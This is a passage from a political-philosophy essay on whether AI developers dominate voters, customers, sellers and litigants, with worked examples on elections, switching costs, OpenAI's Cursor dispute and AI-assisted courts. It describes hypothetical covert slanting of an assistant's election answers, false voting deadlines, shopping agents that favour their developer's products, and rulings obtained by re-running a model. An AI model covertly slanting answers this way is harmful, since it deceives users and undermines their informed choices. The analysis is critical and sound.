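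In most of this research, the models were instructed to persuade. A controller might prefer to slant everyday answers, which would be harder to spot. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work by Potter and colleagues (2024) and by Yousefi and Madsen (2026) showing that ordinary conversations with chatbots can also shift people's political views. But the experiments on deliberate persuasion are a poor guide to how much a subtle slant would shift them.

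### How a small shift could change the winner

Suppose a million people vote for either Alder or Birch, and 30% of them use the same assistant. Its developer wants Birch to win, and the assistant moves 3% of its users from Alder to Birch. Alder loses 9,000 votes and Birch gains 9,000, so the gap between them changes by 18,000 votes, or 1.8 percentage points.

In general, if a share *r* of voters use the assistant and a share *s* of those users switch candidates, the margin shifts by 2 × *r* × *s*, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Keeping a voter at home has about half the effect. If the assistant gave a false deadline to 3% of its users, all of them Alder's supporters, the margin would shift by roughly 0.9 points.

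A shift of 1.8 points would have reversed several recent results. In 2024 Trump won Pennsylvania by 1.7 points, Michigan by 1.4 and Wisconsin by 0.9. Karol Nawrocki won the Polish presidency in 2025 by 50.89% to 49.11%, a margin of just under 1.8 points.

The 30% figure is an assumption, and survey estimates differ. Pew's survey suggests 8%, and 40% of that group wanted suggestions on how to vote. In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, a nonpartisan organisation, two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to search for election information, AFP reports. The two surveys used different questions, and respondents to the second may have counted AI summaries in search engines.

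| Who has the persuasive conversation | Share | Shift in margin if 3% switch |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the Alder and Birch example | 30% | 1.8 points |
| Everyone who has searched for election information with AI | 40% | 2.4 points |
| Everyone using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% | 0.48 points |
| Those who want suggestions on how to vote | 3.2% | 0.19 points |

Even these figures overstate a single developer's power, because they cover all AI tools and no company controls them all. At 8%, the shift would not have changed any of those four results, but it would have reversed the 2020 result in Georgia, which Joe Biden won by just over 0.2 points.

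The 3% is also a guess, because none of the experiments measured it. They mostly tracked changes on a scale. The calculation also depends on several conditions favoring the developer.

The first requirement is full reach, meaning that every user has to have the persuasive conversation. The policy discussions in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people will spend that long on an election unless somebody pays them. About half of American adults use chatbots for some purpose, so an assistant could reach many more people by bringing up politics unprompted, but users would be much more likely to notice.

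The calculation also leaves out rival messages. Real voters hear from friends, advertisers and perhaps a second assistant, and Alder's campaign would respond if it saw its support falling.

Persuasion also fades. If only about a seventh of the people who switched stayed switched, as the follow-up of the policy experiments might suggest, the shift would shrink from 1.8 points to less than 0.3. But a developer can choose when to act, and fading would matter less in the last week of a campaign, which would be an obvious time. People also return to the same assistant, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

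Finally, the slant has to go undetected. A shift of 1.8 points would not stand out in the result, since polls often miss by more than that. But somebody might notice the slant in the assistant's answers, and Birch could lose more votes from the scandal than he had gained from the slant.

### Equal votes and unequal influence

If the developer succeeded, every vote would still count equally. Kolodny's formal measure of equal influence shows why. Imagine an election with 101 voters. A vote is decisive if the other 100 people split fifty-fifty, and Kolodny's measure treats every pattern of their votes as equally likely. The chance of a decisive vote is then the number of ways of choosing 50 people out of 100, divided by the number of possible patterns:

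C(100, 50) / 2^100 ≈ 0.08

The chance is 8% for every voter, and it stays at 8% even if an assistant has persuaded thirty of them to change sides. The measure would detect a rule that gave some people two votes, but not anything that changes how people use the votes they have.

Kolodny's broader idea of an equal opportunity to influence the state is more demanding, because the influence must be "informed" and "autonomous", as Pettit quotes him. An election in which a slanted AI assistant misleads voters fails this test, because those voters are not well informed.

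It is less clear what Kolodny would say about a chief executive who could slant the assistant but never does. Northam seemed to show that he would object to such an unused power. But Kolodny also writes, in a passage that Pettit cites, that equal influence can rest on people's disposition to use their greater power only in ways that respect it. If so, a chief executive firmly disposed to leave elections alone might not damage equal influence, though for Pettit the voters would still be relying on her disposition.

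Kolodny thinks full equality of informal influence may be impossible, since it might require limits on free expression. Teachers, preachers and popular singers have more influence than most voters, and few people would want the state to equalize that influence.

### Which campaigns may use the tools

A controller can also affect an election through the campaigns. If persuasive AI becomes important to winning, a campaign that cannot use the best system will be at a disadvantage. Even if both sides can use it, the supplier can still decide which positions its models will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. For example, an assistant might write strong letters for a tax cut and weak ones against it.

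In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that technology companies dominate political communities whether or not they use their power. He focuses mainly on the algorithms behind social media and digital advertising. The companies operate in many countries, so no single country's citizens can hold them to account, and they change their products faster than legislatures can respond. They therefore end up regulating themselves. Before an important Turkish election, for example, Elon Musk agreed to the Turkish leadership's demands to censor some content on X, and the people affected had no say in the decision.

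Hamilton gives two replies to the suggestion that somebody who dislikes this could delete her accounts. The first is that avoiding the algorithms altogether would mean almost giving up the internet, even for work. The second is that she would still live under the politicians whom other users helped to elect. The second reply is better, and it also applies to AI assistants, because a voter who has never used a chatbot can still live under a government chosen by a chatbot's users.

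Hamilton's most direct example of control over a candidate is from 2024, when Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor. OpenAI blocked his access in order to end the bid. Hamilton grants that the decision may have been reasonable but objects that a private company removed a potential candidate from the ballot.

OpenAI had power over a tool that the candidate wanted and used that power without needing anyone's permission, but it did not control the ballot. A human had to stand as legal proxy for the chatbot, VIC, and the candidacy survived. VIC won 327 votes and came fourth of six, according to *Synthetic political actors*, a survey of AI candidates and parties.

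The same power would matter more over a larger party. In Japan, an AI-centred candidacy for governor of Tokyo in 2024 grew into the party Team Mirai, which won 11 seats in the lower house in 2026 with about 3.8 million votes. If a party like that depended on one company's models, the company might be able to cripple the party's next campaign by closing its account. Candidates who foresaw this might go easy on the company, as the traders of Ashby did with their clerk.

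In his general argument, Hamilton should distinguish more carefully between a company's power to *influence* voters and its power to *interfere* with them. A platform that hides a candidate's posts interferes with voters' choices, but one that carries an honest advertisement does not, even if the advertisement changes more votes.

### Newspapers and television

An obvious objection is that press barons and television networks have been able to sway elections for generations, and democracies have survived. Hamilton accepts that a republican could criticise the older media on the same grounds, and says only that they are outside his subject.

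This is fair, since an old form of domination does not excuse a new one. But if every owner of a large newspaper dominates the public, then the republican theory of freedom seems to condemn any society in which some people have much larger audiences than others, and many readers will take that as a reason to doubt the theory.

Older media faced checks that may not apply to AI assistants. A newspaper prints the same front page for all its readers, so a candidate it attacks can read the attack and answer it the same day. An assistant talks to each user in private and can tell each one something different. A newspaper's owner also needs editors and reporters to slant its coverage, whereas a developer might need only a short change to its model's instructions. And people who buy a partisan paper usually know its politics, while people who ask an assistant about a ballot measure probably think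 they are looking something up.

The contrast between AI assistants and older media is not always sharp. A state broadcaster with no competitors can have enormous power over an election, probably more than any AI company has today. Newspapers can also mislead by leaving things out, and their readers may never learn what was missing. Power over political information is therefore not new, but it may still be harmful, and the restraints on newspapers may not work on assistants.

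### Capacity and checks

A company that runs a popular assistant can already interfere with individual voters, for example by giving thousands of them false deadlines. The accidental errors of 2026 show how easily such answers reach people. For Pettit, whether the company dominates those voters doesn't depend on whether the false answers would change who wins.

The company's capacity to choose the winner is much weaker. It would need a close race, a large share of the electorate using its assistant, and a slant that worked on real voters about as well as persuasion works on paid volunteers. Even in a close race, nobody at the company could be sure beforehand that the slant would succeed. This power is closer to having a heavily funded campaign that nobody else can see than to the Northam firm's power to override an election by voiding ballots. It could still be enough to decide who governs,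 and it will grow if more voters come to rely on one assistant.

Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all told NPR that they were working to keep their chatbots from producing election disinformation. Marketplace reports that popular models also decline to tell people whom to vote for, although according to NPR some chatbots have given users lists of candidates to support. These policies may do a lot of good, but a company can usually drop a policy it has adopted, so the policies alone leave voters dependent on the company's will.

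Voters can partly protect themselves. They can check a deadline on an official website in a minute or two. David Rand, a Cornell University professor who has studied AI persuasion, told Marketplace that people should ask several models the same question and then ask about any differences. This works if the models are independent and voters make the effort. Voters who trust their assistant have little reason to do so, and those persuaded by a slanted answer are the least likely to look for another.

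Outside testers are a stronger check. They found wrong deadlines in several products before the midterms, and the companies had to answer for them in the press. A developer who planned to spread false deadlines would have good reason to fear being caught the same way. But testers send their own questions and cannot see what an assistant tells a particular user who has mentioned her church or her union. They also need a correct answer to compare with the one they receive. Every election office publishes its deadlines, but there is no such reference for how to summarise a ballot measure or in what order to mention a candidate's faults. Without audits inside the company, a developer who favoured one side could hide a slanted summary far more easily than a false date.

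## Power over markets

Republicans who defend markets rely heavily on a difference between markets and elections: a shopper who distrusts one shop can usually go to another, while a voter who distrusts the count in her district can't take her vote to another district. The option to leave protects people who depend on an AI supplier only to the extent that they can leave easily and would know if they had a reason to.

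### Does trade dominate anyone?

Pettit argues in "Freedom in the Market" (2006) that ordinary buying and selling need not dominate anyone. People trade by making offers, which don't interfere with anyone who can turn them down. Pettit agrees with Adam Smith that markets can make people less dependent. A farmhand in a village with one landowner has to keep the landowner happy, but if twenty farms are hiring, he can leave any farmer who bullies him.

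In *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets*, Sagar (2019) complains that Pettit says almost nothing about markets in his major books. Sagar considers this a serious omission because, if the mere possibility of arbitrary interference makes people unfree, markets are a major problem for republicans.

Suppose a baker buys all her flour from one merchant. Either of them can end the arrangement tomorrow with equal ease, for any reason or none, and this freedom is part of what makes a market free. If the merchant's freedom to refuse her makes her unfree, then almost everyone who trades is unfree.

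Pettit has a good answer if other merchants sell flour nearby. The merchant can't stop the baker from baking, and he would only lose a customer by refusing her. "Mere possibility" also overstates what worries Pettit, who counts only power an agent already has. But the objection is much stronger if there is only one mill within fifty miles. Sagar's example of OPEC's power over oil prices is like the single mill, and pointing out that OPEC's members only make offers doesn't help.

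Refusing to sell may not be interference at all. If the merchant simply retires, it seems odd to say that he has interfered with the baker. But he could also use a refusal as a penalty, for example by cutting her off if she gave evidence against his brother. He would then be replacing her option of testifying with the option of testifying and losing her flour, just as an employer who would fire a worker for writing to a newspaper attaches a penalty to a choice that has nothing to do with the job. So a merchant whom the baker can't do without has a power of interference over her, whether or not a plain refusal counts as interference.

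Sagar is therefore right that republicans cannot approve of markets in general. They have to ask about each market whether anyone in it can punish people who displease them.

Other philosophers think this is still too lenient, because it excuses harm that nobody intends. Eric MacGilvray, in *Liberal Freedom* (2022), rejects the distinction between intended and unintended constraints. He asks instead whether a constraint makes people less fit to be held responsible for what they do, and whether humans could remove it. By that standard, a flour price that nobody chose might restrict the baker's freedom as much as a hostile merchant does. MacGilvray concludes that republicans may want markets as a limit on state power, but have no positive reason to value market freedom.

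High prices can ruin people, and a government may have good reason to bring them down. But the distinction still matters, because a shortage and a boycott need different remedies. More flour would end the shortage, but the baker can end a boycott only by giving in to the merchant or finding another supplier.

### The ability to leave

The political theorist Robert Taylor is much more enthusiastic about markets than Pettit. He thinks republicans should celebrate competitive markets because, like the rule of law, they protect individuals from arbitrary interference. If an employer mistreats her staff while other firms are hiring, the staff leave. The more competition she faces, the less she can decide for herself how to treat them, and in a perfectly competitive market she would have no power over them. Real markets fall short of this, so Taylor also favours policies that combine strong competition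 with public support for workers.

This idea is promising for republicans because the ability to leave is a check on power. A worker with other offers doesn't have to rely on her employer's good nature, persuade a judge or win a vote to protect herself.

A servant who can change masters at will still needs a master. Similarly, a business that can't operate without an AI model can escape one supplier's arbitrary decisions by switching to another, but it has to accept whatever all the suppliers do, whether or not they coordinated.

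*What is economic liberty?* sets a republican standard that is stricter than Taylor's. It holds that someone suffers economic domination when her access to "civic capabilities", roughly what she needs to live as a citizen, depends on the arbitrary economic power of others. So it matters what a customer would lose, as well as how many suppliers she has. A supplier of video games and a supplier of the software that a town uses to pay benefits might have equally few competitors, but the second supplier's power is far more worrying.

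### What it costs to change supplier

Suppose an insurer called Marlow uses an AI model from a supplier called Tarn to read its customers' claims. A rival of Tarn sells an equally good model at the same price. To switch, Marlow would have to spend $300,000 rewriting its instructions, testing the new model on thousands of old claims and retraining its staff.

If Tarn raises its prices by an amount that will cost Marlow $200,000 in total, Marlow does better to stay and pay. If the increase will cost $400,000, Marlow does better to leave. In general, Marlow gains by leaving only when

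W > S

where W is the total cost of the worse terms over the time that Marlow expects to go on using the model, and S is the cost of switching. The rival therefore protects Marlow only against changes that would cost it more than $300,000. If the cost of switching fell to $20,000, Tarn could impose at most $20,000 of worse terms before Marlow had a reason to go.

Suppose that Marlow plans three years ahead and pays Tarn $1 million a year. Ignoring interest, the most that Tarn could add to the bill is:

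| Cost of switching | Largest increase per year | Share of the annual bill |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $100,000 | 10% |
| $20,000 | about $6,700 | 0.7% |

These figures assume that the rival's model is equally good. If it made mistakes that cost Marlow another $150,000 over the three years, Tarn could impose terms that were $450,000 worse in the first case and $170,000 worse in the second. Low switching costs therefore protect customers much less when one supplier's model is far better than the others.

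An economist might point out that Marlow may well pay a fair price overall, because Tarn had to compete for its business. Perhaps Tarn offered a large discount at the start because it expected to raise prices later. But Tarn can also use its position to get things other than money. It could ask Marlow to drop a lawsuit or to stop lending its expertise to a regulator, and Marlow would have a financial reason to agree as long as agreeing cost it less than $300,000. Tarn has this power even if it has never raised its prices.

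Suppliers will always have some power over their customers, since changing supplier always takes some trouble. Pettit's eyeball test tolerates trivial penalties, but whether a penalty is trivial depends on who has to pay it. A $20,000 loss could go unnoticed at an insurer but might force a freelance translator to close her business.

### OpenAI's decision about Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among AI models from several developers. In June 2026 Elon Musk's company SpaceX announced that it would buy Anysphere, the start-up that makes Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, as Shah and Kalia (2026) report. SpaceX had already merged with xAI, Musk's AI company. According to Fortune (2026), it wanted a coding product to compete with those of Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI was therefore supplying models to a tool that now belonged to a competitor.

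Two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end the contract. In a statement of 28 August, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), the company proposed to cut off Cursor's access on 12 November and said Cursor would get none of its future models.

OpenAI's main reason for cancelling the contract was that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It said Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI also said it had a new level of accountability for how people used Astra, its next model. The cancelled contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days.

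The decision also had commercial advantages that OpenAI did not list among its reasons. An analysis by the market research firm IDC, *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), describes the decision as using access to models to compete and strengthening Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. A supplier can sincerely distrust a customer and also benefit from dropping it. Outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered, but for Pettit, whether OpenAI had the power doesn't depend on its motives.

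Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that OpenAI's models accounted for only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic, according to Hart (2026) in *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor after the cutoff by opening their own OpenAI accounts and paying OpenAI's standard prices, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.

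OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new date, according to the French technology site Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models, including Astra, in Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections over how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

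OpenAI credited technical progress by the two companies' teams, but Clubic points out that it has not explained why it was firm in August and accommodating in December. TechCrunch has guessed that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX wanted to protect a product it had just paid $60 billion for. Nobody has confirmed either guess.

### Customers who kept their access

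Before its announcement, OpenAI already had this power over any other customer whose contract has a similar clause, and it would still have it if it had said nothing. The announcement only gave these customers some evidence that OpenAI was prepared to invoke such a clause.

A customer with no connection to Musk might reasonably feel safe, because OpenAI based its decision on particular breaches by particular companies, gave long notice, and changed its mind before anyone lost access. But that customer still relies on OpenAI's good opinion, and how much this matters depends on what the contract allows OpenAI to do.

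The contract with Cursor limited OpenAI's power quite tightly, while the clerk of Ashby faced no such limits. The clause applied only for a while after a change of owner, and a court could presumably have enforced the notice period. Within these limits, however, OpenAI did not need anyone else to agree that its distrust was justified.

Cursor was also unusually well placed to cope. If Truell's figure is right, it could have sent the affected traffic to other models fairly easily, although we can't tell from the figure how many users chose Cursor for OpenAI's models or how much they would have missed Astra. Cursor's new owner was worth more than $2 trillion in June and trained its own models. A start-up that had built its only product around one OpenAI model would have had much less bargaining power and might not have survived until December.

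Companies may also adapt to OpenAI's power without receiving a notice, as the traders of Ashby adapted to their clerk's power. If a competitor of OpenAI offers to buy a start-up whose product depends on an OpenAI model, the founders now have to ask whether they would lose access to the model if they sold. No evidence has emerged that anyone has turned down an offer for this reason.

Suppliers should still be able to refuse some customers. A developer that could never refuse a customer could not stop one from using its model to commit fraud, and would itself be at the mercy of customers who broke their contracts. The republican objection is to refusals that nobody outside the company can review. An outsider could at least have checked OpenAI's reasons, since a court record would show what Musk had admitted under oath.

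### When AI agents do the shopping

Cursor knew that it was about to lose OpenAI's models, and Marlow would notice if Tarn raised its prices. A supplier could also use its position in ways that are much harder to see. It could give its own products a slightly faster version of a model than it sold to their competitors. An assistant that recommends accounting software could put its developer's package first. And if customers let AI agents buy things for them, whoever controls the agents could influence those purchases.

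Experiments suggest that these agents may be easy to influence. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which 100 AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and 300 others represented businesses. When the search tool returned ideal results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers. But all the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

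Amine Allouah and colleagues, in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), sent AI agents to shop in a mock online store and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. Every model favoured the top row of the page, but the favoured column varied between models. The agents tended to avoid products labelled "sponsored" and to prefer those that the store endorsed. The researchers also found that a seller could increase its sales substantially by making small changes to its product descriptions to suit the agents.

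Both experiments show that a marketplace could steer an agent's purchases just by changing the order of offers or adding an endorsement, without any access to the agent. The agent's developer could steer them more directly by changing its instructions or training, although neither experiment tested whether a developer had deliberately biased an agent. Both experiments used artificial markets, and newer models may compare offers more carefully than the models of 2025 did.

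Suppose a popular AI agent buys 10,000 office printers a month for its users. One manufacturer, Hale, sells a printer for $200, and a company partly owned by the agent's developer sells an equally good one for $204. If the agent always chose the $204 printer, each buyer would lose $4. Most buyers would never find out, and those who did would be unlikely to switch agents over $4. Together the buyers would lose $40,000 a month, and Hale would lose $2 million in monthly sales.

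Competition between agents does little for Hale. Taylor's remedy works for people who can take their business elsewhere, but Hale is not the developer's customer. It needs the buyers to leave, and they have little reason to, with only $4 each at stake. If Hale's owner depends on these sales for her living, the developer dominates her when it knows it could divert them at will and nobody could stop it, even if its agent has always chosen the cheaper printer.

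A seller might suspect that an AI purchasing agent was biased against her if her sales fell, but any one purchase would look like a reasonable choice between two similar machines. To prove it, she would need the records of thousands of purchases, which the agent's developer has.

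## Power over courts

If Hale's owner suspected that the agent was diverting her sales, she could sue its developer, and a judge could order the developer to hand over its records. Courts are an important remedy for other people's power. But the judges, police and officials who apply the law also have power, because the law leaves so much to their judgement. On one republican view, machines should take over some of their work.

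### Taking discretion away from officials

Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that automating the law can make people freer. They count as automation any system that replaces human discretion in administering, enforcing or adjudicating the law, from a camera that tickets drivers for running red lights to an algorithm that decides who gets bail.

Sparks and Jayaram start from the point that laws can't apply themselves. Suppose the police may search anyone of whom they have a "reasonable suspicion". Citizens had an equal say in adopting this standard, it rests on reasons that everyone accepts, and anyone can contest a search. Pettit thinks that official discretion is compatible with freedom under such conditions, as long as people also have good grounds to trust the officials and abuses are punished. Sparks and Jayaram disagree, because the standard is so vague that the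 authorities will often defer to the officer's own view of it. Whether someone gets searched therefore still depends largely on what the officer decides, even if the officer means well, just as a slave is still subject to the will of a kind master.

Pettit could reply that somebody has to apply the law, and that without effective enforcement citizens would dominate one another. *Rule by Automation* argues that a person no longer has to apply it. Its argument addresses the three parts of the republican complaint in turn. An automated system is not an agent and has no will, so it can't dominate anyone. It follows its rules without discretion, which makes decisions more consistent and lets people plan around them. And since its decisions don't depend on its mood, nobody has to flatter it or fear offending it, so it does well on the eyeball test.

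Sparks and Jayaram also borrow an idea from Kolodny, who sees an advantage in living under old laws because the dead people who made them can't be anyone's social superiors. They think the same is true of a machine that applies the laws.

Sparks and Jayaram consider the objection that an automated system is only a tool of the officials who design it. They reply in part that even a self-serving official would have to set the criteria in advance and could no longer decide each case as it came. Lovett makes the same point about public rules, which at least let people know where they stand. But Sparks and Jayaram accept that many republicans would want more, so they set three conditions. The people's representatives, or officials they delegate to, should introduce the system. People should be able to contest its decisions, and it should give weight only to factors that everyone can accept. A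 bank's loan algorithm fails all three, because customers don't choose the bankers, can't appeal, and have to live with criteria that suit the bank.

This is a good argument for red-light cameras, because they make a driver's penalty depend on whether he stopped at the line rather than on whether a traffic officer liked him.

### Where the discretion goes

The argument is weaker where the law is vague. Suppose an AI model reads an officer's report and rules on whether his suspicion was reasonable. The standard is as vague as before, so something still has to settle the borderline cases. If the model's developer settled them by choosing training examples, the developer has much of the discretion that the officer had. If nobody chose how to settle them, and the model's rulings are a by-product of its training text, then nobody dominates anyone through them, but people can hardly plan their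 lives around them.

Consistency isn't automatic. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same file can produce different rulings on different runs. Suppose a tenant would win her case in 70% of runs and her landlord in 30%. If the court runs the model once, the tenant faces a sort of lottery, which is a poor way to decide a lawsuit but doesn't put her in anyone's power. Now suppose that a clerk can quietly run the model again. The chance that at least one of five runs favours the landlord is

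1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

so a clerk who wants the landlord to win can usually find a ruling to that effect, and it will look like any other. A court can reduce the randomness or turn it off. But if the model's answer also changes with the wording of the question, the clerk can reword the question until he gets the ruling he wants. The less stable a system's answers are, the more discretion it leaves to the person who operates it.

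The claim that an automated system has no will may also be false for some AI systems, which may by now meet Pettit's definition of an agent. But the operator and the developer already give reason to doubt the argument, even if no AI system is an agent.

### A tenant's claim, from filing to appeal

Suppose that Ruth sues her landlord for a £3,000 deposit, in a court that relies on a model from a supplier called Orrin.

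The model first checks Ruth's claim form and puts the case in a queue. Somebody who wanted to hurt her could do so without rejecting the claim, by having the model mark it for manual review, where it might sit until she gave up.

The judge then asks the model for earlier cases about deposits. If it leaves out the one that helps Ruth, the judge is unlikely to notice, because she doesn't know the case exists. Selecting which cases the judge sees is a form of control over the agenda. The model then drafts a ruling. The judge reads it carefully and changes whatever seems wrong to her, but the draft already sets which facts come first and which of Ruth's photographs are mentioned.

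Formally, the judge makes the decision. For the smallest claims, the court might let the model decide alone, and Ruth could then appeal to judges who use the same model.

| What changes | Who could change it | Effect on Ruth alone | Effect on all tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | The officials who buy it | None, unless they can pick a model for each case | The court adopts a model that reads tenants' rights narrowly |
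| Instructions | Court staff or Orrin | The model discounts her photographs | The model discounts every tenant's photographs |
| Updates | Orrin | The new version reacts to her name | Thousands of rulings shift overnight |
| Withdrawal of service | Orrin, or a government that can compel it | Her lawyer loses access | The court can't hear their claims |

A human judge at the end of this process protects Ruth less than one might expect. The judge can overrule anything she notices, and a good judge will notice a lot, but she sees the case largely as the model presents it.

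### Singling out one litigant

The table's last two columns correspond to what Pettit calls discriminatory and discretionary power. Automation is supposed to be particularly good at removing discriminatory power. The reply to the "tool" objection depends on this, because it holds only if the criteria stay the same from one case to the next.

Automating a court's decisions doesn't guarantee that it applies general rules. To take away Ruth's deposit by statute, a parliament would have to pass a law with her name in it, which everybody could read. An instruction about Ruth in the court's software might be one line that only its writer ever sees, and he could delete it the next morning. The court therefore has to make sure that nobody can secretly add an exception.

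General changes are easier to detect afterwards. Suppose tenants normally win half of the 400 deposit claims the court decides each year, and a secret instruction cuts their share to 45%, so they win 180 cases instead of 200. The number of wins varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10, so a shortfall of 20 or more would happen by luck in only about one year in forty. A tenants' association that kept count would become suspicious after a year and fairly sure after several such years, if the mix of cases hadn't changed.

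Counting the court's rulings can't help Ruth, because the overall figures look normal and she lost only one case, which she might have lost anyway. She could ask someone to run her case through the model again many times, with her own name on the file and then with a different one. If the model finds for her in 40 runs out of 100 under her own name and 70 out of 100 under the other, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the test has to use the same version of the model with the same instructions, and Orrin may have replaced that version by then. If Orrin runs the model on its own computers, Ruth also has to trust Orrin to run the test honestly.

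People harmed by a general rule can at least compare their cases and campaign together, but a litigant who has been singled out is alone, and outsiders can't easily tell her apart from everyone else who lost and thinks they should have won.

### The prosecutor's email

Withdrawal of service is the crudest of the four changes. A dispute over email at the International Criminal Court (ICC), the tribunal in The Hague that tries people for war crimes and other grave offences, did not involve AI but gives some idea of what withdrawal could mean.

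In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions over the International Criminal Court's attempts to prosecute citizens of the United States, or of American allies such as Israel, that had not accepted its jurisdiction. The United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, at the same time (National Law Review, *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*). That May, court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Associated Press, published by PBS as *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*).

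Microsoft (2025) told the Danish press that it had been in touch with the International Criminal Court throughout a process that ended in "the disconnection of its sanctioned official", but that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, repeated the denial to journalists.

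The two accounts are compatible, because a customer can keep its service while one of its users loses access. In its statement, Microsoft did not say who had disconnected Khan. In February 2026 a Microsoft vice-president, Hugh Milward, told British MPs that it had been the court's decision, and compared the court to Parliament, whose own IT staff decide which members have email (Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct his evidence and apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to a summary by The Register in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. That undermines the claim that the court disconnected its own prosecutor, but it doesn't contradict Microsoft's original denial, which was about service to the court as a whole.

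It is unclear who closed the account, but in either version the decision began in Washington. If the court closed it, it was responding to American sanctions, as Milward said. Others adapted without being ordered to. Court staff told the Associated Press that businesses and charities had cut back their work for the court because they feared becoming targets. PBS reports that six senior officials had left over concerns about sanctions.

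### Working by permission

The United States then sanctioned more individual officials of the court. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards and began to lose services from Amazon and Google, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. In August 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane (OFAC, *International Criminal Court-related Designations*, 2026). On 9 October it sanctioned the court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the purpose was to cripple "its ability to operate against us", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026).

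The court kept operating that day because the Treasury also issued licences for some dealings to continue. One covers email, web hosting and video calls. The broadest licence, which covers the court's ordinary operations, is due to expire on 7 April 2027. The American government can adjust that licence depending on whether the court's member states address American concerns, according to a government notice that appears in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026).

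This is very close to the republican picture of the kind master. The court's staff can send email and pay the rent, but only with a foreign government's permission, and that government has openly tied the broadest permission to concessions it wants. Congress or an American judge might restrain that government, but the court's own judges and the people who look to the court for justice can't.

Rubio's supporters would object that the court itself claims power over Americans who never agreed to it. A republican theorist can take that complaint seriously, and it would justify some check on the court, though not obviously one that a single government can strengthen whenever it dislikes a prosecution.

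The American government also has reasons for restraint. Cybernews reports that Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, reads the licence for email as an attempt to avoid encouraging Europeans who want to stop relying on American technology. Using the power may therefore harm American interests, which makes the domination less severe, but Washington still decides whether to accept that harm.

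Khan could move to another email provider because email services are much alike, and the court has since replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product. A court that used one AI model to sort claims, find precedents and draft rulings would find it harder to switch. It would have to test a replacement on old cases before trusting it with new ones, while litigants waited. If its staff had stopped doing this work themselves, they might not be able to take it over until the replacement was ready. A supplier or government that could cut off the model would have power over the judges even if it never did so.

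### Appealing to the same system

Sparks and Jayaram require that automated decisions be contestable, and they allow the appeal to go to either a human or another automated system. The value of an appeal to a second system depends heavily on what counts as "another" system.

An appeal would probably correct fewer honest mistakes if the panel relied on the same model as the original court. If 100 tenants lost cases they should have won, an independent panel that judges such cases correctly nine times out of ten would reverse about 90 of the decisions. A panel that gave the same file to the same model might reverse almost none, because whatever caused the model's first error would probably cause it again.

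Suppose a court uses the same model, made by a company called Orrin, to decide tenants' cases at both a first and a second hearing. If somebody at Orrin has tilted the model against tenants, the second hearing wouldn't protect them, because the same person controls both. Using a rival company's model for the second hearing would be much better, because no single company could decide both rulings. The two models might still share some mistakes, having learned from many of the same texts. Using two different Orrin models might catch some honest errors, but Orrin could still alter both.

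A human panel is beyond Orrin's power only if it can do its work without Orrin's model. Judges who rely on the model's summary of a case cannot reliably notice that it left out a precedent, as they could by reading the original file and looking up the precedents themselves.

Sparks and Jayaram point out that a human appeal brings discretion back in. They think automating the first stage is still worthwhile, because a first decision has consequences even if someone later reverses it. They're right, since Ruth may have to do without her £3,000 for a year. But this also means that if Orrin tilts the first ruling, even a perfect appeal can't make up for the year Ruth spent without the money.

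### From many officials to one supplier

Automation lowers domination in some cases. Suppose a town uses a program to set parking fines by a published formula. Anyone can run the program to check their fine, only a public council vote can change the formula, and a magistrate hears appeals. If the software supplier vanished, a clerk could calculate the fines by hand. The officials who used to set fines as they pleased have lost that power, and nobody else has gained it.

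Suppose 200 judges in Ruth's country each decide 50 deposit claims a year, and Orrin's model takes over all 10,000. If neither the judges nor Orrin had to answer to anyone, each litigant would move from one judge's power to Orrin's, so a simple count of dominated people would not change.

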